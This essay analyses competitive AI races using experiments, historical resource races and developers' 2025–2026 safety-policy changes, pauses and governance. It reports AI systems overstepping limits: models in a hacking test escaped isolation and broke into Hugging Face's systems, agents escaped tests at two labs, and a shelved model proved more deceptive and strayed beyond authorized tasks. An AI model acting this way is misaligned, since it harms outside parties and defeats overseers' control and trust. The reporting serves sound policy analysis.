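In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, pairs of people played the role of competing AI companies. Each round, both players chose between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and earned them more immediately. The race lasted at least five rounds and could end at any time after that, when the leader won 100 points. A winner who had always chosen unsafe development faced a 10%, 60% or 90% chance of losing everything, depending on the group.

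Over a race of average length, two players who always chose safety would each expect 59 points. If both always chose unsafe development, each would expect 61 points at the lowest risk, 27 at the middle risk (60%) and 7 at the highest (90%). The experimenters predicted that people would play more safely at 90% than at 60%, but found no significant difference. The best predictor of an unsafe move was an unsafe move by the rival in the previous round.

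The researchers found that pattern only after their planned tests had failed, so it needs to be replicated. If it holds, the same habit could also calm a race, because people were more likely to play safely after their rival had. But in this game, the danger fell only on the player who took the risk, so no player could ruin both companies at once.

In *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues had seven language models play the same race. In the first five rounds, people in the original experiment had chosen unsafe development 56% of the time. The models ranged from 17% for GPT-5-nano to 83% for one version of Gemini, with Claude Opus 5 at 33%. People also varied widely from one another, while runs of the same model tended to be similar. If companies left such decisions to AI systems, the level of risk might depend on which model they used.

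But a model's moves may not reflect an understanding of the game. Pham and colleagues found that a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but calculated expected payoffs correctly only 17% of the time. They did not run the full test on the seven models, so a low rate of unsafe moves may reflect a habit of wording rather than a considered preference for safety.

When a rival can strike first, waiting even one round may be too dangerous. In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, Chupilkin (2026) had four language models play 320 games in which each agent could attack or do nothing. Any attack ended the game. An agent did best by attacking a peaceful rival and worst by staying peaceful while the rival attacked. Both did better if neither attacked than if both did.

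| Version of the game | Games that ended in an attack |
|---|---|
| Two agents, unknown length | 65% |
| Three agents | 81.3% |
| Two agents who can send messages | 42.5% |
| Two agents who know there are ten rounds | 100% |

In the basic version, nearly all the attacks came in the first round. When the agents knew the number of rounds, they reasoned backwards from the end. No agent has a reason to hold back in the last round, so none can expect peace then, which removes the reason to hold back in the round before, and so on to the first round.

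A race to settle space has something like a last round, after which the shares are fixed. Ostrom's groups also played a limited number of rounds, but they could talk, and they mostly kept their agreements. Chupilkin did not test messages together with a known ending, the combination that would be most relevant to a takeoff.

A larger gap in this evidence is that by May 2026 nobody had published a comparison of language models with people in Tullock contests or all-pay auctions, according to *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026). Ferraz and Houf's agents were networks trained on bids, not language models. In bargaining and cooperation games, language models usually behave more fairly or cooperatively than people do, or come closer to equilibrium. *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026) reports that they tend to cooperate over several rounds when the game is not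 zero-sum. An AI-run contest might therefore waste less than the human ones in Sheremeta's survey, but this is a guess.

### Halibut and oil

Laboratory players risk pocket money. Fishermen and oil companies have raced with their own boats and land, and they burned a great deal anyway.

A joint Canadian and American commission capped the yearly catch of Pacific halibut to protect the stock, but any fish under the cap belonged to whoever caught it first. Canada also limited the number of licences in British Columbia, but licence holders still raced, using better equipment and larger crews. Grafton, Squires and Fox (2000), in *Private Property and Economic Efficiency*, report that the season there shrank from 65 days in 1980 to six in 1990. Crews fished around the clock in any weather. Processors received a year's supply within a week and had to freeze more than half of it.

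In 1991 Canada gave each licensed vessel a fixed share of the halibut catch. Owners no longer gained by hurrying, and the season lengthened to more than 200 days. The proportion of halibut sold fresh rose from 42% to 94%. Alaska, where the season had shrunk to two or three openings of about a day each, adopted a similar system in 1995.

The quotas ended most of the waste but did little for anyone outside the race. Vessel owners received them for free, based largely on past catches. Crew members, who had run the same risks, got none, and newcomers had to buy or rent a share from an existing owner. An agreement among AI developers to divide space according to their current strength would similarly give shares to those already competing and do little for anyone else.

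American oil companies raced to drill because, under the rule of capture, oil belongs to whoever brings it to the surface, even if it has flowed from under a neighbour's land. Landowners who could not afford to drill lost their oil to those who could. In 1914 the director of the US Bureau of Mines estimated that unnecessary wells cost $50 million a year, when the country's annual output was worth $214 million. Rapid pumping also released the underground pressure that pushes oil towards the wells, leaving much of the oil in the rock.

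After the East Texas oil field was discovered in 1930, companies pumped so much that the price of oil fell from about a dollar a barrel to little more than ten cents. The governor sent in the National Guard in August 1931 to shut the wells. Texas then limited production, but at first it based each owner's allowance largely on the number of wells they had, which rewarded owners for drilling more. A rule that divided outer space by the number of machines each party had put there would similarly encourage parties to send more machines.

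The best remedy was to run each field as a single unit and divide the profits. Everyone stood to gain, yet owners often argued for years. Libecap and Wiggins (1985), in *The Influence of Private Contractual Failure on Regulation*, attribute these disputes to unequal information. Once companies had drilled, each knew more about its own land than the others did, so they could not agree on what each share was worth. Agreement was much easier before drilling, when nobody knew who had the best land. Much of Wyoming's oil was on federal land, where the rules encouraged early agreements, and by 1975 fields run as single units produced 82% of the state's oil, compared with 20% in Texas.

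In a takeoff, developers who do not yet know which of them will lead have more reason to accept an even division of resources than they will after one has pulled ahead. But the oil companies also had a government that could enforce the contract, and nobody could pump a field dry before a court had time to meet.

### The speed race in trading

Fast traders compete to trade at out-of-date prices. When a price moves in Chicago, a trader who reaches New York first can buy related shares at the old price before the seller withdraws the offer. Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015), in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, followed one pair of closely linked investments. As traders got faster, the typical opportunity shrank from 97 thousandths of a second in 2005 to 7 thousandths in 2011, but the typical profit per unit traded hardly changed. One company spent about $300 million on a straighter cable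 between the two cities to save three thousandths of a second, but microwave links soon made it too slow.

Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2022), in *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"*, studied races between high-frequency traders using London Stock Exchange records that included failed attempts to trade as well as completed trades. A typical race lasted 5 to 10 millionths of a second, and the average prize was about £2. Races were so frequent that the prizes added up to an estimated $5 billion or so a year across the world's stock markets. This estimate covers the prizes, not what firms spent to win them. Ordinary investors, who take no part in the races, pay for the prizes through slightly worse prices.

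Six firms accounted for more than 80% of the wins and losses, and the race has not ended. Each firm can lose one round and win the next, so none has much reason to give up. Deng and colleagues found this pattern the most wasteful, but a takeoff with a runaway leader would not follow it.

Budish and his co-authors propose replacing continuous trading with an auction every fraction of a second. Traders whose orders arrived in the same interval would compete on price, so a tiny speed advantage would usually be worthless. In Tullock's terms, the auction makes speed less decisive. An exchange or regulator would have to be willing to change the rules, but exchanges make money by selling fast connections.

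### Antarctica and outer space

Governments could impose quotas on fishermen and production limits on oil companies. But no government has authority over rival states, so Antarctica is a closer comparison to a race between great powers.

By the 1940s seven countries had claimed parts of Antarctica, and the claims of Argentina, Britain and Chile overlapped. The countries were competing for territory and any minerals that might lie under the ice. The rivals spent money on bases and naval expeditions, and in 1952 Argentine forces fired a machine gun over the heads of a British party landing at Hope Bay. The United States and the Soviet Union had made no claims but reserved the right to make them.

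Twelve countries, including all of these, signed the Antarctic Treaty in 1959. Under Article IV, countries keep their existing claims but may not make new ones. Nothing they do while the treaty is in force can strengthen a claim, which removed the reason to arrive early. The treaty also bans military bases and lets its voting members inspect each other's stations at any time. In 1991 the members agreed to ban mining as well.

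Only countries that carry out substantial research in Antarctica can vote on how it is managed, which in practice excludes most countries. During the 1980s, Malaysia led objections at the United Nations to a small group of countries managing a whole continent. The excluded countries have still lost less than outsiders did in the other races, because the voting members have not taken the minerals either.

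In 1959 nobody knew how to make money from Antarctic minerals, so the countries that signed the treaty gave up only a distant possibility of profit, much as the Wyoming companies did before they drilled. The treaty has lasted more than sixty years, but in that time no member could have used a few months' head start to seize the continent and keep everyone else out for good.

Space was in a similar condition when states negotiated the Outer Space Treaty of 1967. Article II forbids nations from appropriating any part of space by claiming sovereignty over it, using it or occupying it. Unlike the Antarctic agreements, the treaty does not ban mining. It lets countries visit each other's installations on the Moon and other celestial bodies, with advance notice and on a reciprocal basis, but this right does not cover a swarm of solar collectors in orbit. The Moon Agreement of 1979 would have put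 mining under an international system that shared the benefits, but the United States, Russia and China never joined.

A country can leave the Outer Space Treaty by giving one year's notice. A year is short in ordinary diplomacy, but an economy that doubled every two months would grow 64-fold in that time. A leader could therefore give notice, obey the treaty while building its launchers on Earth, and be free to claim what it liked by the time they were ready.

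## What AI developers and governments have done under competition

Since early 2025, AI developers have loosened some of their safety commitments with their rivals in mind. In the second half of 2026, developers also paused training, shelved a finished model and gave outside inspectors access to their work. They did this while competing closely, so competition has not always lowered standards.

### What each company may do if a rival moves first

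OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each publish a safety framework that lists dangerous abilities, such as helping an amateur make a biological weapon, and sets out what the company will do before it trains or releases a model that has them. Each company writes its own framework and can change it.

Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, required it to pause training if its models became more capable than its safety measures could handle. The company dropped that promise on 24 February 2026. An executive told Time magazine that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), dated July, similarly argues that if one developer stopped while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections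 would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic added that this had not happened yet, so it gave up the promise because of a race that it expected.

Anthropic replaced its old promise with conditional ones. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon build a "highly capable" model, it will delay its own until it can make a strong argument that the risk of catastrophe is contained. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

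Neither promise covers a close race against a careless rival, which is when a leader in Armstrong's model drops its precautions to stay ahead. Anthropic says it would strongly consider a pause even then, but it has not committed to one. The promises also apply only to models that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and engineers at a competitive cost, or that coincide with a doubling in the rate of AI progress plausibly caused by automated research. In July, Anthropic clarified that the second test is not met if AI merely offsets a slowdown from other causes.

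OpenAI's April 2025 *Preparedness Framework* allows the company to loosen its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the danger has changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that the change does not meaningfully add to the overall risk. It also promises to remain more protective than the other developer. Google DeepMind's February 2025 *Frontier Safety Framework* is vaguer. It presents some protections as recommendations for the whole industry, and Google's own adoption of them may depend on whether others adopt similar ones.

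In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised that if a safety-conscious project came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and help it instead. In Dai's button game, that would be a promise to surrender. But OpenAI alone would judge whether a rival was safety-conscious enough to qualify.

People still argue about how much Anthropic gave up. In a LessWrong forum discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one commenter insisted that the old policy read as unconditional, and that Anthropic could have said so in writing if it had always meant to follow the policy only as long as others did the same. The October 2024 version did contain an exception, in a footnote, for cases where a rival was about to pass a danger threshold without safeguards. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi writes that many close observers think Anthropic broke its word, and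 that some concluded that no developer's safety commitment is worth much.

The changes did not all go in one direction.

| Date | Company | Change | Effect on the commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | OpenAI | May loosen safeguards if a rival releases a risky system | Weaker |
| May 2025 | Anthropic | Excludes more kinds of insider from the thieves its security must stop | Weaker |
| February 2026 | Anthropic | Drops the promise to pause | Weaker |
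| February 2026 | Anthropic | Must publish regular reports on the risks of its models | Stronger |
| April 2026 | Anthropic | Its oversight trust may ask for outside reviews and must approve the reviewers | Stronger |
| September 2026 | OpenAI | Calls for written safety evidence before large training runs continue | Stronger, but only a guideline |
| November 2026 | Anthropic | Waits 14 days before using a new model to improve later ones | Stronger, but an experiment |

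Anthropic attributed the May 2025 change to a better understanding of who might steal a model, so competition may have had nothing to do with it. The February 2026 change is the clearest case of a race to the bottom in this record, since the company said it wanted the rule and was giving it up because others would not follow it. The abandoned rule could have stopped a training run for months, while the promises that survived mostly require disclosure, which takes little time.

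### OpenAI's pauses

A developer can weaken its commitments without becoming less cautious in practice. OpenAI slowed down several times in 2026, although it had made its framework more permissive the year before.

The first slowdown followed two events that summer. During an internal test of hacking ability, OpenAI's models escaped from the environment meant to isolate them and, without being told to, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* explains that the models were running with reduced safeguards so that testers could see their full abilities. OpenAI also found early evidence that its next model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level for cyberattacks in the company's framework. On 7 August, it announced that it was slowing Astra's development. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models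 Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that on 18 August OpenAI paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error, while it tightened security.

The delay to Astra was short. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, confirmed that the model had reached the Critical level, the first model to do so, and described the stronger safeguards it would have on release. Astra was on the market by 11 September, five weeks after the first warning.

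OpenAI then paused work again after a research model gained limited access to the internet. It stopped all training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026. The company now runs its most advanced training without live internet access. Reuters reported on 28 September that OpenAI had also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. OpenAI's head of safety, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had more trouble staying within the tasks it was authorized to do.

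Shelving a finished model is better evidence of restraint than a pause that a company can fit around its other plans. OpenAI had already paid to train GPT-6.1 Astra, and a rival could win customers while it was off the market. But the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November, so the company went without its planned release for only weeks. OpenAI was also short of computing power at the time. Siddiqui (2026) reported in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that in early September the company stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200-a-month service because demand for Astra was so high. A company with customers waiting may give up less by interrupting a training run, since it could use some of the freed chips to serve them.

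Misbehavior by OpenAI's own models had caused most of these pauses. A developer whose system breaks into another company faces lawsuits and angry customers, so it has a selfish reason to stop. The models of AI races, by contrast, are mainly about a danger all developers share. OpenAI's conduct shows that a developer will stop for a few weeks after a visible failure of its own. It is much weaker evidence about whether a developer would stop because of a danger it had only predicted, with a rival a month behind and most of the world's future output at stake.

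### Did rivals slow down too?

On 11 September, news came out that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had told staff he was considering a voluntary pause coordinated with rivals. Within days, Dario Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), which called on developers to improve their models more slowly. Altman and Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX also develops AI, both responded favourably.

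Amodei gave two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, because AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors. The second was the attack on Hugging Face, and he feared that in six to twelve months a similar swarm of agents could take over much of the internet. He did not give OpenAI's August pause as a reason. So the attack seems to have influenced a rival more than OpenAI's pause did, and there is no clear evidence that any rival slowed down because OpenAI had.

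On 30 November, Anthropic announced that it had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January (Parekh, 2026, *AI: Dario's ‘Pacing 2.0’*). It also promised to wait 14 days after training any model that advances the state of the art before using it for research on making later models more capable. Amodei wants a law requiring a wait of 60 to 90 days.

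In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) argues that the 14-day promise is hopelessly inadequate. He supposes that six more generations of models would be enough to reach a decisive level of ability. The promise would then add at most 84 days in total, and probably less, because researchers can keep working with the previous model while they wait. Amodei's proposed law would add up to 12 to 18 months of delay. Amodei has written that an extra year or two spent on alignment could greatly reduce the danger. By his own estimate, the delay Anthropic has adopted alone is much too short, and the longer delay he thinks would help requires everyone to take part.

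Parekh notes that Anthropic's share price rose by about 8% in early trading on the day the delay was announced. The company had first sold shares to the public on 19 November. One morning's trading could reflect many things, but the rise is some evidence against the claim that shareholders make restraint impossible.

Karpf, who writes about technology companies and politics, doubts that these companies should set the pace. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he points out that Anthropic was winning the commercial race when its chief executive proposed slowing it. A limit on everyone's speed would help preserve that lead. The proposal is therefore weaker evidence of sacrifice, though it may still be sincere and right, and a company that was behind might view it differently. In Roussel and colleagues' model, a clear leader may likewise pause while the laggard takes advantage of the pause.

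AI developers have moved more visibly toward outside inspection than toward slowing down. In a September essay, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, whether or not anyone else did. By mid-October, six staff members of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, had such access. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. A month later, OpenAI announced agreements with four organizations, including METR. These organizations publish independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

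Amodei would call this a "Race to the Top". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he says that when candidates choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few have done so, he says, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. Amodei is Anthropic's chief executive and is describing his own company's influence. The White House had also urged developers to admit evaluators, in an agreement called the Accord on Super Intelligence, so OpenAI may have been responding to the government as much as to its rival.

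Quick monitoring usually makes a pause easier in Fudenberg and Koh's models, and evaluators could still provide it. METR now works inside both companies, so in principle it could confirm to each that the other had stopped. Its current agreements cover safety practices, and neither company has promised to stop if the other does.

### Agreeing on a limit

Rivals who want to slow down together must first agree on what to measure. In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed common limits that developers would promise not to cross until they had better ways to understand and monitor their models. He suggested basing the limits partly on perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of text. More capable models generally have lower perplexity.

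A limit on error per token would treat companies unequally because they cut text into tokens, or pieces, of different sizes. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...*, points out that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, so each token is easier to predict. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total error of 120, but one divides it into 120 tokens and the other into 180. Their errors per token are 1.0 and 0.67. A rule that stopped training once error fell to 0.7 per token would stop only the second model, although the two are equally good. Measuring error per character would remove this particular problem, but each company would still have an incentive to argue for whichever measure put its rivals closer to the limit, as the oil companies did over how to value their land.

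The law is another obstacle to coordination. Amodei writes that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" without government support. Competition law exists largely to stop rivals from agreeing to limit what they sell, and an agreement to delay better models could closely resemble that. OpenAI likewise wants to combine collective action by developers with government measures that change developers' incentives.

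### What governments have done

Governments spent much of 2025 making it easier for AI developers to race. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), Abiri, a law professor, describes the "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that a country must give up safety rules to win the AI race. In May 2025 the US House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI, but it did not become law. Its supporters warned that the country would lose to China without it. OpenAI and Google also cited competition with China in their advice to the government that spring.

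Abiri replies that a lead gained this way does not last. The gap in performance between the best American and Chinese systems shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. If rivals catch up within months, a country gives up its safety rules permanently for a temporary advantage. This argument is strong if AI progresses at ordinary speeds, but weaker in a fast takeoff, when a few months' lead could decide who makes the first claims on space.

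By September 2026 OpenAI was asking for regulation. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026), who runs OpenAI's global affairs, called for mandatory national safety rules and endorsed four California bills, some of which the company had previously declined to support. Lehane attributed the change to the recent jump in AI capabilities. In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, firms have a selfish reason to want such rules, but a company can also ask for regulation because it expects to shape it.

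American policy had also changed by then. A presidential order in June 2026 called for a voluntary framework under which the government could examine leading models for up to 30 days before release. The White House presented the framework to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and others on 4 August but decided not to publish it (Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). Smaller developers complained about being left out. A secret framework does little to ease competitive pressure, because a developer is more willing to wait if it knows its rivals must wait too.

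The reviews may also come at the wrong stage. A developer could still use a model under review internally to build the next one, so a 30-day delay in release does not necessarily slow the process that worries Amodei most. His proposed waiting period has the opposite gap, since a company could sell a new model immediately but not use it to improve its successor.

The government may also have more power than "voluntary" suggests. In June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, argued in October that the result was a licensing system in practice. If officials can take a model off the market, developers gain less from finishing it first. But a system that depends on officials' discretion could favor the developers with the best political connections.

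Congress had not passed any of its main proposals by early December, according to the news site Transformer. Two of them would directly affect the race. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer released an advanced model. The draft SAFE AI Act would let the government limit how fast capabilities grow and would make developers pay for unintended harm their models caused to others. Liability would make each developer bear more of the harm it now leaves to others, but it cannot work for a catastrophe that leaves no courts to award damages. Most of the draft's measures would also take 18 months to start, by which time an economy that doubled every two months would have grown 512-fold.

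Since August 2026 the European Commission has had binding powers to restrict a model's access to the European market and to fine its developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the Commission planned formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI after both disclosed that agents had escaped from tests and hacked other systems. A company with a turnover of €100 billion would risk a fine of €3 billion, which is small compared with the profits from winning a takeoff. Losing European customers would be a bigger threat, but only while the company needed customers. Some lawyers think the law does not cover such tests because of an exemption for research.

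China announced in November 2026 that it would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life of an AI system. The same month *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published a warning that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. The United States and China have also agreed to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents. These steps weaken the claim that China will race whatever anyone else does, which was the strongest reply to the case against racing. However, none of them is an agreement on how fast to develop AI. Amodei wants talks with China while the United States keeps its limits on chip exports. Those limits slow China down but also give it a reason to distrust the talks. President Trump told foreign leaders on 19 November that the United States opposed "any form of robust regulation".

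### Promises to share the gains

Almost all of these measures concern safety. If they worked perfectly, the winners of a safe race could still keep nearly everything.

The best-known proposal for sharing is the Windfall Clause, a profit-sharing contract of the kind Tan suggests, which Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute set out in 2020. A company would sign well before it was clear who would win, and would pay only once its profits passed a share of world output, such as 1%. World output is now more than $100 trillion a year, so at that threshold a company would owe nothing until its annual profits passed $1 trillion, far more than any company has ever made. Signing early is therefore cheap, as it was for the oil companies that divided their fields before drilling. None of the leading developers is known to have signed.

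If one did, somebody would need the right to sue when it failed to pay. A contract with a charity or a government would give that party the right, but a public statement of intent generally would not give it to anyone. The company might also move its profits into another firm that had not signed, or become so powerful that no court could make it pay.

In 2019 OpenAI capped its investors' returns. Its first outside investors could receive at most 100 times what they put in, and anything above the caps would go to the nonprofit that controlled the company. In October 2025 OpenAI replaced the caps with ordinary shares. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the company and a right to more shares if the share price rose enough.

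An example with invented numbers shows why the difference matters so much in a takeoff. Suppose investors put in $50 billion and their returns are all capped at 100 times their investment, so they can receive at most $5 trillion. The last column gives the Foundation a fixed 26% and ignores its right to more shares.

| Total eventually paid out | Nonprofit's part under the caps | Nonprofit's part with 26% of the shares |
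|---|---|---|
| $2 trillion | nothing | $0.5 trillion |
| $10 trillion | $5 trillion | $2.6 trillion |
| $100 trillion | $95 trillion | $26 trillion |

If OpenAI becomes one of the largest companies in history, the nonprofit's shares will be worth more to it than the caps on investors' returns would have been. The caps would have been worth far more if OpenAI came to produce most of the world's output, the case they were designed for. OpenAI gave them up while raising enormous sums to keep pace with its rivals, and investors usually prefer uncapped returns. This is the clearest example of competition reducing what outsiders might receive, and it did not make AI more dangerous.

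The attorneys general of Delaware and California negotiated conditions on the change and can enforce them. The Foundation also appoints the company's board. But the Foundation decides how to spend its money, beginning with a $25 billion commitment to health research and to protecting society against AI's risks, and no member of the public can claim a share. Its 26% stake could also shrink as the company issues more shares. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman signed on 30 November 2026, says AI should "maximize human empowerment", but this is an aim that nobody could sue to enforce.

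Amodei wrote in January 2026 that Anthropic's co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. That is much more generous than the 10% in Alexander's story about moons, but it covers only the founders' own holdings, and they choose the recipients. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, and OpenAI's business now is too, so their directors must weigh a stated public purpose against shareholders' profits. Under Delaware law, only shareholders with a large enough stake, not the intended beneficiaries, can sue directors for failing to do so.

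Ordinary tax is the largest binding claim outsiders have on these companies. The US federal rate on company profits is 21%, more than most voluntary schemes would collect, and the government can seize the property of a company that does not pay. But Congress decides who receives the money, and more than 95% of the world's people live in other countries. Foreign governments can tax what an American developer earns from their citizens, as long as the developer wants to keep selling to them, but they have no claim on what its machines might build on an asteroid.
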